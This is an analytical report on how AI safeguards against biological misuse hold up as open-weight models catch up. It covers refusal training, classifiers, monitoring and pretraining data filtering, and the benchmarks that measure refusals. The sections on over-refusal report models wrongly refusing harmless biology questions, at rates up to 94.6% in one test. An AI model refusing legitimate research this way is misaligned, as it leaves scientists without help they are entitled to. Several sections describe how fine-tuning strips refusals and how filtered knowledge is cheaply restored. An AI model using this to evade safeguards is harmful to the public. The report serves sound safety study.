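On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government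 sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

*Kimi K3*, an analysis in the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives some support to the second view. It attributes the model's strength to good work in known areas such as data, algorithms and training environments, done with far fewer resources than the American companies have. Both explanations could be true, since a company can distil some abilities and build others itself. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 lagged so much further in hacking than in general ability.

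Distillation trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs. If the stronger model is closed and refuses dangerous questions about biology, its outputs contain little direct material on those subjects. But the new model can still learn general scientific reasoning from them, then gain biological knowledge from published papers. Refusals may therefore slow the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it.

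Theft or a leak would remove the lag, because whoever got the original model wouldn't have to build an equivalent. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A thief could also take an unreleased model, in which case the public might get the ability before paying customers did.

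The last route is independent reproduction. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which one leading company makes an advance, its rivals work out how it was done, and the gap closes again. The paper dates each cycle from the closed model that began it. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model of the "reasoning" era, appeared in September 2024, and an open DeepSeek model matched it 8.5 months later. In the next era, when companies began to use models as agents that carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

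Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each era. Three eras are few for a trend, and the researchers chose the starting models and the tests themselves. They measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, and by then its makers had usually moved on to better models. This is the right measure for a fixed danger, such as the ability to give expert help with a particular biological task, because later improvements in closed models don't change that danger.

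Boltz-1 is the clearest case in biology of an open model reproducing a closed one. According to Teran, its developers used a quarter of the computing that AlphaFold 3 had needed. Google DeepMind had withheld AlphaFold 3's code, but the Boltz-1 developers could work from the method published in *Nature* and from the public archive of protein structures.

### What a four-month lag means for a control

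Suppose a closed model first becomes able to give expert-level help with a dangerous biological task on 1 January. Its developer trains it to refuse such requests and monitors its users, and both measures work perfectly. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, one with the same ability appears around 1 May. Anyone who cannot get help from the closed model can then use the open one, so the developer's measures have protected the public from that ability for about four months.

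The closed developer's controls would still be useful after May, because its newer models would have abilities that no open model had. At any given time, such controls cover the most recent four months of progress, so they keep any particular ability out of reach for at most four months.

The example assumes that the general lag also applies to biology, that somebody publishes the matching model, and that its users can remove any safeguards and get the hardware to run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A person who wants to avoid cloud companies might have to wait up to a year instead of four months.

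The computation needed for training falls over a longer period. If a developer needs 10^26 operations to reach some level of ability today, and efficiency rises sixfold a year, the requirement after *t* years is 10^26 / 6^*t*. After two years it is about 2.8 × 10^24, roughly half of what Epoch estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, so many companies could manage it. After four months it is still about 5.5 × 10^25, which far fewer companies can manage.

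| Time since the first training run | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 4 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The result is sensitive to the rate, as the right-hand column shows. The calculation also assumes that progress continues at a constant pace, that it applies to biology as much as to other subjects, and that smaller developers learn the better methods soon after the leading companies do. It leaves out the cost of experiments, failed runs and data.

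### Why the lag could widen

Closed developers keep some models private, and Raschka points out that they may have reached a given score earlier with those models. Epoch AI says its own estimate has the same limitation. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5. In that case, counting from the end of training would add nearly four months to the usual figure. If companies keep their best models internal for longer, outsiders will also be unable to distil them, but the developer's own staff could still misuse them and outsiders could still steal them.

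Unequal access to computing power could widen the lag too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China, where most of the leading open-weight developers are. So far those developers have kept up despite the shortage. If the next advances depend mainly on very large training runs, better methods may not be enough to make up for having less computing power. The lag could also grow if more publishers adopted something like DeepSeek's tiers, which depend on comparisons with the best open and closed models.

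In biology, how soon open models catch up may depend on data. Teran found that existing datasets are biased towards well-studied organisms and common proteins, and that data are scarcest for the rare cases that matter most for both discovery and misuse. A company or government that paid for new experiments and kept the results private would have data that competitors could not get by downloading papers or copying a method. The experts Teran interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. Some thought the data already exist and models only need to use them better, in which case a private dataset would give its owner a much smaller lead.

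## Safeguards that depend on the developer running the model

The safeguards around a closed model can keep dangerous biological help away from the public in the months before an open-weight model catches up. Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Refusal training is the only layer of Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology safeguards that is part of the weights, and people who download a model can remove it by fine-tuning.

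### The layers around a hosted model

OpenAI first applied its stricter biological safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run programs. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on requests it should decline, so that it responds to a question about making a weapon with a refusal or a general, harmless answer. This takes some tuning, because training that increases refusals of dangerous requests often increases refusals of harmless ones too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, is better than its predecessor at both refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones.

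Because these refusals are stored in a model's weights, a downloaded copy keeps them until someone removes them by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. They also cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes weakened a model's safeguards. A hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes could therefore make it refuse less without intending to.

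The next layer checks requests and answers from outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small AI systems, called classifiers, that look for restricted biology. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 answers instead. Opus 5 has less biological ability, so it could do less for an attacker. Anthropic's staff write rules for what counts as restricted and train the classifiers on examples based on those rules, so they can change what is restricted without retraining Fable.

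A classifier is a program separate from the model. Someone who downloads the model gets the classifier only if the developer publishes it too, and can avoid its restrictions by not running it. Casper and colleagues still think such classifiers are worth publishing. A school or company that wants the protection can use them.

Account checks let a company offer the same model to different people with different limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers the latest Mythos only to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives approved professionals more permissive access to several of its models.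 OpenAI has given vetted biodefence partners a life-sciences model called GPT-Rosalind, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026).

If a company published the weights of such a model, everyone would have the same file and the company would have no accounts to check. A hosted service can check accounts, but the checks are imperfect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks.

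Monitoring can detect patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's report covers activity that its threat team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* says the report includes five biological cases. The company banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, although it had not established that the scientists involved meant harm.

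Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos models. This is consistent with their stronger safeguards working, but people had little opportunity to misuse Fable 5 in biology, because it came out only in June and at first blocked nearly all biology. Developers can also ban the wrong people. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users of all kinds in the second half of 2025, and it reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3% of the number of appeals.

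When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer gets no records and has no accounts to close.

The last safeguard is the developer's ability to change all the others after release. The standard that Anthropic applied to its strongest models in May 2025 requires measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the models' knowledge of biological and similar weapons. Attackers keep trying new approaches, so the company has to keep adjusting its defences, which it can do for every user at once on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model has to get the safeguards right before publication.

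### Why publication cannot be reversed

OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, but copies of published weights soon spread to laptops, company machines and sharing sites in many countries. People fine-tune many of these copies, combine them with other software and publish the results under new names, and others then modify those versions. Casper and colleagues point out that these chains of modification often cross national borders, that any participant can introduce harmful behaviour, and that responsibility becomes hard to assign. To recall its model, a developer would have to find all the modified versions as well as the copies of the original.

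If the developer of an open model publishes a version that corrects a fault, a hospital will probably install it. Someone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old copy, so the correction mostly reaches people who were unlikely to cause harm. The developer also may not learn of a fault, because it has no logs of private use.

Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, with a period of limited access before the developer releases the weights. During that period, the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Spending a few months on this is sensible, especially for a company that already hosts its own models. However, it would not reveal what the model can do after someone modifies it or combines it with tools that don't yet exist.

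### Unlearning

A developer would have less need to supervise or recall a published model that did not contain dangerous knowledge. Developers can try to remove such knowledge through unlearning, which means training the finished model further so that it loses its ability in a chosen subject but keeps its other abilities.

Researchers have so far found that people who hold the weights can undo late changes such as unlearning with few resources. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge just after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to publish. Casper and colleagues want developers to test protected models under realistic tampering too. Unlearning could still add a layer of protection to a hosted model, where the company controls any retraining. For open-weight models, leaving the dangerous material out of the training data has proved more resistant to tampering.

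### How often models refuse

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from biotechnology, has measured refusals across much of the industry. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a test of 542 questions and requests. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them by hand, and each one had to pass three rounds of expert review. They fall into three sets:

| Set | Number of prompts | Correct response |
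|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk information | 249 | Refuse all general users |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the general public, answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to risky subjects | 144 | Always answer |

The researchers gave each of 52 models from ten developers every prompt ten times. Three AI models, at least two of them among the 52 tested, then judged by majority vote whether each response contained the substance of what the prompt had asked for. On the 398 prompts in the first two sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The highest rate for an open-weight model was 47.1%, far below the rates of the closed models that refused most often.

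However, several closed models, mostly older or smaller ones, refused less than 30% of requests. Newer models often refused far more than earlier ones from the same company. Much of the variation therefore reflects how much effort developers put into safeguards. Developers of open models could narrow the gap with closed models by making the same effort.

A narrower gap would help against casual users, but even an open model that refused 96% of the dangerous prompts would offer little protection against someone able to fine-tune it. BioTIER tests open models as their developers published them, with their refusals intact, so the 47.1% figure doesn't measure how altered copies behave.

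Marshall and colleagues also asked what a user could gain by trying several models. The most permissive model answered 95.2% of the dangerous prompts on its own, and adding five more models raised this only to 97.5%. The other developers' caution therefore made little difference to which answers the public could get. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strong safeguards on closed models give little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available.

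That conclusion depends on how good the permissive models' answers are, which BioTIER does not measure. Its graders counted a response as an answer if it gave the kind of information requested, even if that information was incomplete or wrong. A weak model that answers everything may be less useful to an attacker than a strong one that occasionally answers a dangerous request. So the 95.2% is an upper limit on the share of requests in this test for which the most permissive model gave useful information.

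The results also show that a hosted service can change substantially without a new model. The researchers tested four leading closed models in May 2026 and again on 2 July. One stayed at about 95%, two fell by 12 and 15 percentage points, and the fourth rose by 28. SecureBio attributes the rise to refusals the developer added at the programming interface. If that model had been open-weight, copies already downloaded would not have improved. The two falls show that a company can also weaken a hosted model's safeguards, on purpose or by accident, without its customers noticing.

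### Refusing legitimate scientists

A safeguard can also fail by blocking people it should help. Most models answered more than 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but the lowest rate was 76.3%. The models that refused dangerous requests most reliably tended to answer the fewest harmless ones. Most of the questions they wrongly refused were close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, such as general questions about biosafety or virology. Stricter safeguards don't always lead to more wrongful refusals. The model whose refusals of dangerous prompts rose by 28 points answered almost exactly as many harmless ones as before.

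Working scientists may have a harder time than these figures suggest, because their questions are more detailed and more often dual-use. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, tested 19 leading models in May 2026 on 141 research prompts, written in groups of three that shared the same task and differed only in the level of biological risk. One model refused 0.1% of the prompts and another refused 94.6%. Whether a biologist can use AI for a given piece of work may therefore depend largely on which company's model the laboratory has bought.

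Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests, including harmless ones, when it launched Fable 5. It had found that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious user. Its classifiers were not yet precise enough to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, and the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August 2026 it introduced a better classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now reach Fable. At the time of the change, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

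Customers who run into too many refusals can leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Some of the alternatives are open-weight, like the Chinese model that Hugging Face turned to during its security investigation. If biologists also switch to open-weight models, hosted services will lose legitimate customers, and companies will see less of the field they are trying to monitor. Verification programmes reduce this problem for established laboratories, but they are harder to use for students, or for researchers at small institutions without the right paperwork.

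### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't count on monitoring to discover how people misuse them, so it has to estimate the worst use in advance. Earlier open-weight developers reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates describe only the released version of a model, which a determined attacker would alter.

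Researchers at OpenAI made the estimate before the company published gpt-oss in August 2025. They altered versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and kept those versions private. They assumed an opponent with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This test is more demanding than the one in DeepSeek's policy, which leaves the trained refusals in place.

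For biology, the researchers tested planning, practical know-how and the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, mostly using harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. SecureBio ran four more tests. The main closed model used for comparison was a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

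On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two were about equal on average. The altered model was still much worse than human experts at finding faults in procedures. It generally scored higher than three leading open-weight models of the time, though often only slightly. The ordinary gpt-oss added less to what open models could already do, since another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

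Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI considered this finding when deciding to release the model. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers had not altered the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much capability gpt-oss added. But their training material was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

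The comparison also covers only the models and tools of August 2025. The published weights of gpt-oss have not changed since, but people can now run them inside better software that did not exist when OpenAI tested the model. Hanna Foerster, the Cambridge researcher, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this software, known as a harness, which lets a model use files, run code and act on its own.

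Newer open models need their own tests. In November 2026 an open-weight model matched the general score of Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to a model that Anthropic considered too risky to offer without strict biological safeguards. Nobody has published a comparison of the two in biology, and a finding about gpt-oss doesn't show how they would compare. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High threshold, and developers would probably need new methods to keep publishing models safely.

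## Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Filtering the training data should protect an open model better than training it to refuse. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and someone who retrains the model can recover it. If a filter kept the knowledge out, that person has to teach it to the model. Experiments published since August 2025 mostly support the Singapore Consensus, which rated filtering the hardest safeguard to remove, but the other safeguards are weak. Where researchers have given a cost for fully or partly undoing a filter, the computing came to less than $1,000.

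### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

Fine-tuning usually changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier researchers who called this change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. A little further training undoes the change. If a model never learned the subject, anyone who wants it to have the ability needs suitable texts and enough computing power to teach it. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, explains in a plain summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses.

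To keep a subject out of the training data, the developer sorts a huge collection of documents by subject, usually with a small program trained on labelled examples, then removes the ones it flags and trains the model on the rest. To measure the filter's effect, researchers train a second model in the same way on the unfiltered collection and compare the two on the removed subject and on everything else. If the filter is good, the model trained on the filtered data is much worse at the removed subject and no worse at anything else.

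This comparison requires training at least two models from scratch, which few academic groups can afford. Some companies can afford it, but EleutherAI points out that the several large developers that report filtering for safety haven't described their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made. These developers have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret and also worry about copyright lawsuits.

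Dangerous biology is hard to filter out because useful and dangerous passages can appear on the same page. An overly broad filter keeps the model from learning ordinary biology, but the model can still learn from the dangerous fragments that an overly narrow filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short French passages scattered through English documents.

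Rathi and Radford therefore tried removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, a model of the largest size predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the
figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

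### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested filtering on biology itself. They trained several language models from scratch that differed only in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers had more than 400 million documents to sort, so they began with a check that took little computing, comparing each document against a list of about 6,000 specialist terms. About nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. The strictest filter discarded all the others. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the last stage of training to restore harmless documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

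The researchers measured the missing knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is harmless in itself but close to subjects relevant to weapons. A model could score 46% on this test just by always choosing the longest answer, while guessing among the four options should give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

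On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They kept their general ability, which the researchers tested with questions on 53 subjects outside biology and with everyday reasoning and reading tasks. EleutherAI mentions a slight drop in general knowledge under the strictest filter. It was surprised that the loss was so small, since the filter had removed nearly a tenth of the documents, most of them probably harmless.

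The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of related text, for up to 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). They had found no earlier attempt on comparable models that ran longer. The filtered models improved but still ended up noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Models protected only by changes made after training returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of tampering. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as these models did.

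They also retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This broke the safeguards added after training but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing biology. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own unrelated documents is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident, though the same process can accidentally undo trained refusals.

### What a filtered model can still do

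A filtered model can use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. An additional safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models much worse at using the summaries, but retraining undid it.

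This matters because people now routinely connect models to search engines. O'Brien and colleagues reply that when a search can find the dangerous information, the user could have found it without a model, so the model adds little. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so when the hard part is understanding a technical paper, combining several of them or working out why an experiment failed. A filtered model keeps the general scientific ability for such work, and the *Deep Ignorance* test covers recall of facts, not planning or troubleshooting.

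A company that hosts its own model can benefit from the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could leave dual-use biology out of the model, keep it in a separate database and connect that database only for trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because it can't control what people connect to the model.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers had trained models on data with toxic text removed, and O'Brien and colleagues found that these models did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that answering a scientific question requires precise facts, which appear in only a small part of the training data, while producing abusive text requires no particular knowledge. A filtered model may therefore lack knowledge of a dangerous technique but still try to help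 with it.

The researchers also trained the models on false information about the removed subject, to see whether this worked better than filtering alone. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues list further limitations of their study. Their models had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of the same size. Their tampering attempts show only the minimum a better attacker could achieve. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can easily run several thousand more.

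### The price of undoing the filter

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put that extra cost at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that four retraining runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours in all and 8.5 per run. Maiwald and colleagues allow ten chip-hours for one run at $5 each, which comes to about $50.

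The estimate assumes that the person already has suitable training material and knows how to retrain a language model. It may also be somewhat low, because Maiwald and colleagues treat the run as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas EleutherAI says the filtered models were still behind when it ended. But even if full recovery took ten times as long, it would cost about $500, far less than the more than $200,000 spent making the research dataset and test that O'Brien and colleagues used.

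### Biological models trained without viruses

Few biological models have any safeguards. When developers do add one, they usually exclude data from training. They can filter the data by organism, which is easier than judging whether a paragraph is dangerous.

The best-known case is Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute in California and its partners. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on more than nine trillion DNA letters from all domains of life, as they describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. They then published the weights, the code and the filtered training data.

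Brixi and colleagues checked that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses, and its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random", according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. The model was still useful for other tasks, such as predicting which human mutations cause disease. By March 2026 people had downloaded it more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face.

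EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, took a similar approach with ESM3-open, which designs new proteins. Its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Anyone who wants the weights must also state their name, institution and intended use, and accept a non-commercial licence.

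In October 2025, Wei, Che and colleagues introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and applied it to the smaller version of Evo 2. They found that further training could weaken the effect of the exclusion. When the new training data came from close relatives of the viruses in the test, less than an hour of training on one chip could bring the model's predictions for excluded viruses up to the level it reached on ordinary DNA. Training on more distant relatives worked slowly, and in one case it produced no significant improvement.

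Wei and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity carried some information about the excluded viruses before any retraining. They used this information to predict the effects of mutations about as well as they could with a protein model trained on unfiltered data. Presumably, many rules of protein chemistry hold across all of life, and Evo 2 had learned them from other organisms. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) similarly warn that large collections of data from unregulated organisms may still contribute to dangerous abilities.

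These results are less alarming than they sound. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson add that Evo 2's predictions of mutational effects reach a correlation of only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. They consider that far too low for reliable misuse, and still call filtering a useful first step.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) had likewise shown that retraining could improve Evo 2's performance on viruses excluded from its training data. But Evo 2 also has no unfiltered version for comparison, so, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how much of the lost performance these attempts recovered.

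Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins widened as the models grew. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, growing to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered model only 36% as much as the unfiltered model on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

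A narrow filter achieved much of this. In a model with 650 million parameters, a broader filter that removed about 42 times as much data made the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as large. Developers who want their models to remain useful for ordinary virology may therefore not need to exclude data on every virus.

However, when Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the excluded material, the models regained almost all of their lost performance at every size. At 3 billion parameters, the computing cost $47 to $79. The researchers concluded that filtering is moderately effective at removing the ability, but that someone with modest resources and the relevant data can undo it. Because that conclusion could help such a person, they did not release the models or the retraining code.

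Their measurements concern how well a model predicts proteins, and no accepted method exists for converting such scores into a level of danger.

### Whether small models predict large ones

Researchers have tested filters on models far smaller than the ones that cause most concern. Mistral's Large 4, for example, has about 145 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. How well filtering works on larger models depends on how the amount of ability a filter removes, and the effort needed to restore it, change with model size.

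Filtering the training data appears to be more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine in language models. Maiwald and colleagues found it for viral proteins, and cite a study with the same result in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. The agreement across such different models is encouraging, though all of them are small.

The effort to restore the ability is harder to read, partly because researchers measure it differently:

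| Researchers | Largest model | Removed subject | Effort to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters (language) | Biology close to weapons subjects | Still incomplete after about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion (language) | Medicine | With token filtering, 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (protein) | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |

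Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover the filtered knowledge, which suggests that filters become relatively easier to undo as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share. The conflict may come from how the teams trained their models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so they measured recovery against a larger total, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

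The dollar cost of restoring the protein models rose with their size. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, it was about $1 for the model with 150 million parameters, $14 for the one with 650 million, and $80 for the one with 3 billion. The last increase was roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the 3-billion-parameter one would cost about $8,000 (80 × 100). The cost rose much more steeply between the two smaller models, and at that rate it would be about $200,000 (80 × 100^1.7).

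Such a projection from three points can't show what would happen with a leading model, but the range of costs suggests who would be deterred. A hobbyist would hesitate at $8,000 and give up at $200,000. When OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss, they imagined an opponent with at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could afford either amount.

Better methods may make the missing knowledge even harder to restore. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of them. Their largest model had about 1 billion parameters. Bringing it up to the unfiltered model's level on medical text took 20 times as much further training as it took for a model protected by filtering alone.

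Suppression still took little training to undo, however. The model recovered after about 2.1 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training, compared with about 100,000 tokens with filtering alone. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model kept some advantage over ordinary document filtering to the end, but not over token filtering. Suppression also reduced the model's ability in biology, though far less than in medicine.

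The 100,000 tokens are far fewer than the 300 million that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed before it could predict medical text as well as its unfiltered counterpart, which a model can probably do largely by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, which requires knowing the facts. That test is closer to what matters for misuse, so the larger figure is probably the better guide for language models.

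Another difficulty is that none of these small models could reason well. A leading model may be able to work out some of what was left out of its training, much as Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed good at hacking after Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training. It can also make better use of documents that someone supplies. Filtering could therefore reduce recall more in larger models, as the experiments suggest, and still prevent less misuse.

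### Computing, data and skill

For models of the sizes tested so far, the computing power needed to undo filtering is not a serious obstacle. Step 3 of the argument is that people who hold the weights can undo most restrictions cheaply. Whether filtering is an exception therefore depends on how hard it is to get the necessary data and skill.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for language models. The $200,000 dataset they used was a fairly harmless substitute, and they think a dangerous one would take more expertise to assemble. They suggest collecting good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars, but add that nobody has studied how its quality affects the result. EleutherAI therefore claims only "resistance" for its filter, not robustness, and hopes this will be enough against people who lack data.

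Filtered data is much easier to replace for protein models than for language models, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding and preparing them out of their estimate. This ease of access is probably the most important difference between the two kinds of model. Restoring what filtering removed from a language model requires finding, selecting and checking specialist writing, whereas scientists have already sorted the material needed for a protein model. Filtering gives the most protection when people can't obtain the excluded data elsewhere.

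Data can cost far more to produce than a model costs to train. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 with current hardware. The public archive of protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. They think the need for data may also strongly limit harmful abilities, but stress that this is uncertain.

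Lack of skill is a weaker barrier to undoing these filters than it was when most of them were designed. Righetti and colleagues report that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, partly reversed Evo 2's data exclusion over a weekend, using an AI coding agent and about $760 of computing. Their trial had no comparison group, and the improvement on viruses outside the training material was not statistically significant. It is also weak evidence of what someone with no AI experience could do. Still, coding agents have improved considerably since the trial in March 2026, and a safeguard that depends on retraining being difficult will get weaker as they continue to improve.

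### Whether a filter that stops only casual users is worth having

Filtering the training data places little burden on a developer. In *Deep Ignorance*, it added less than 1% to the computing required and did not noticeably harm most of the model's other abilities. It needs no monitoring, and its effect lasts through ordinary adaptation of the model. It also works against someone who has got past the model's refusals, because the model still lacks the information. Many people who might misuse a model would presumably ask it some questions, get poor answers and give up.

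Filtering the training data stops casual users only until one person with the necessary data and skill restores the missing knowledge and publishes the model. Casual users can then download it as easily as the original. People may be less willing to share such models than models that no longer refuse requests, because restoring the knowledge is harder than removing refusals and the purpose is more plainly suspect.

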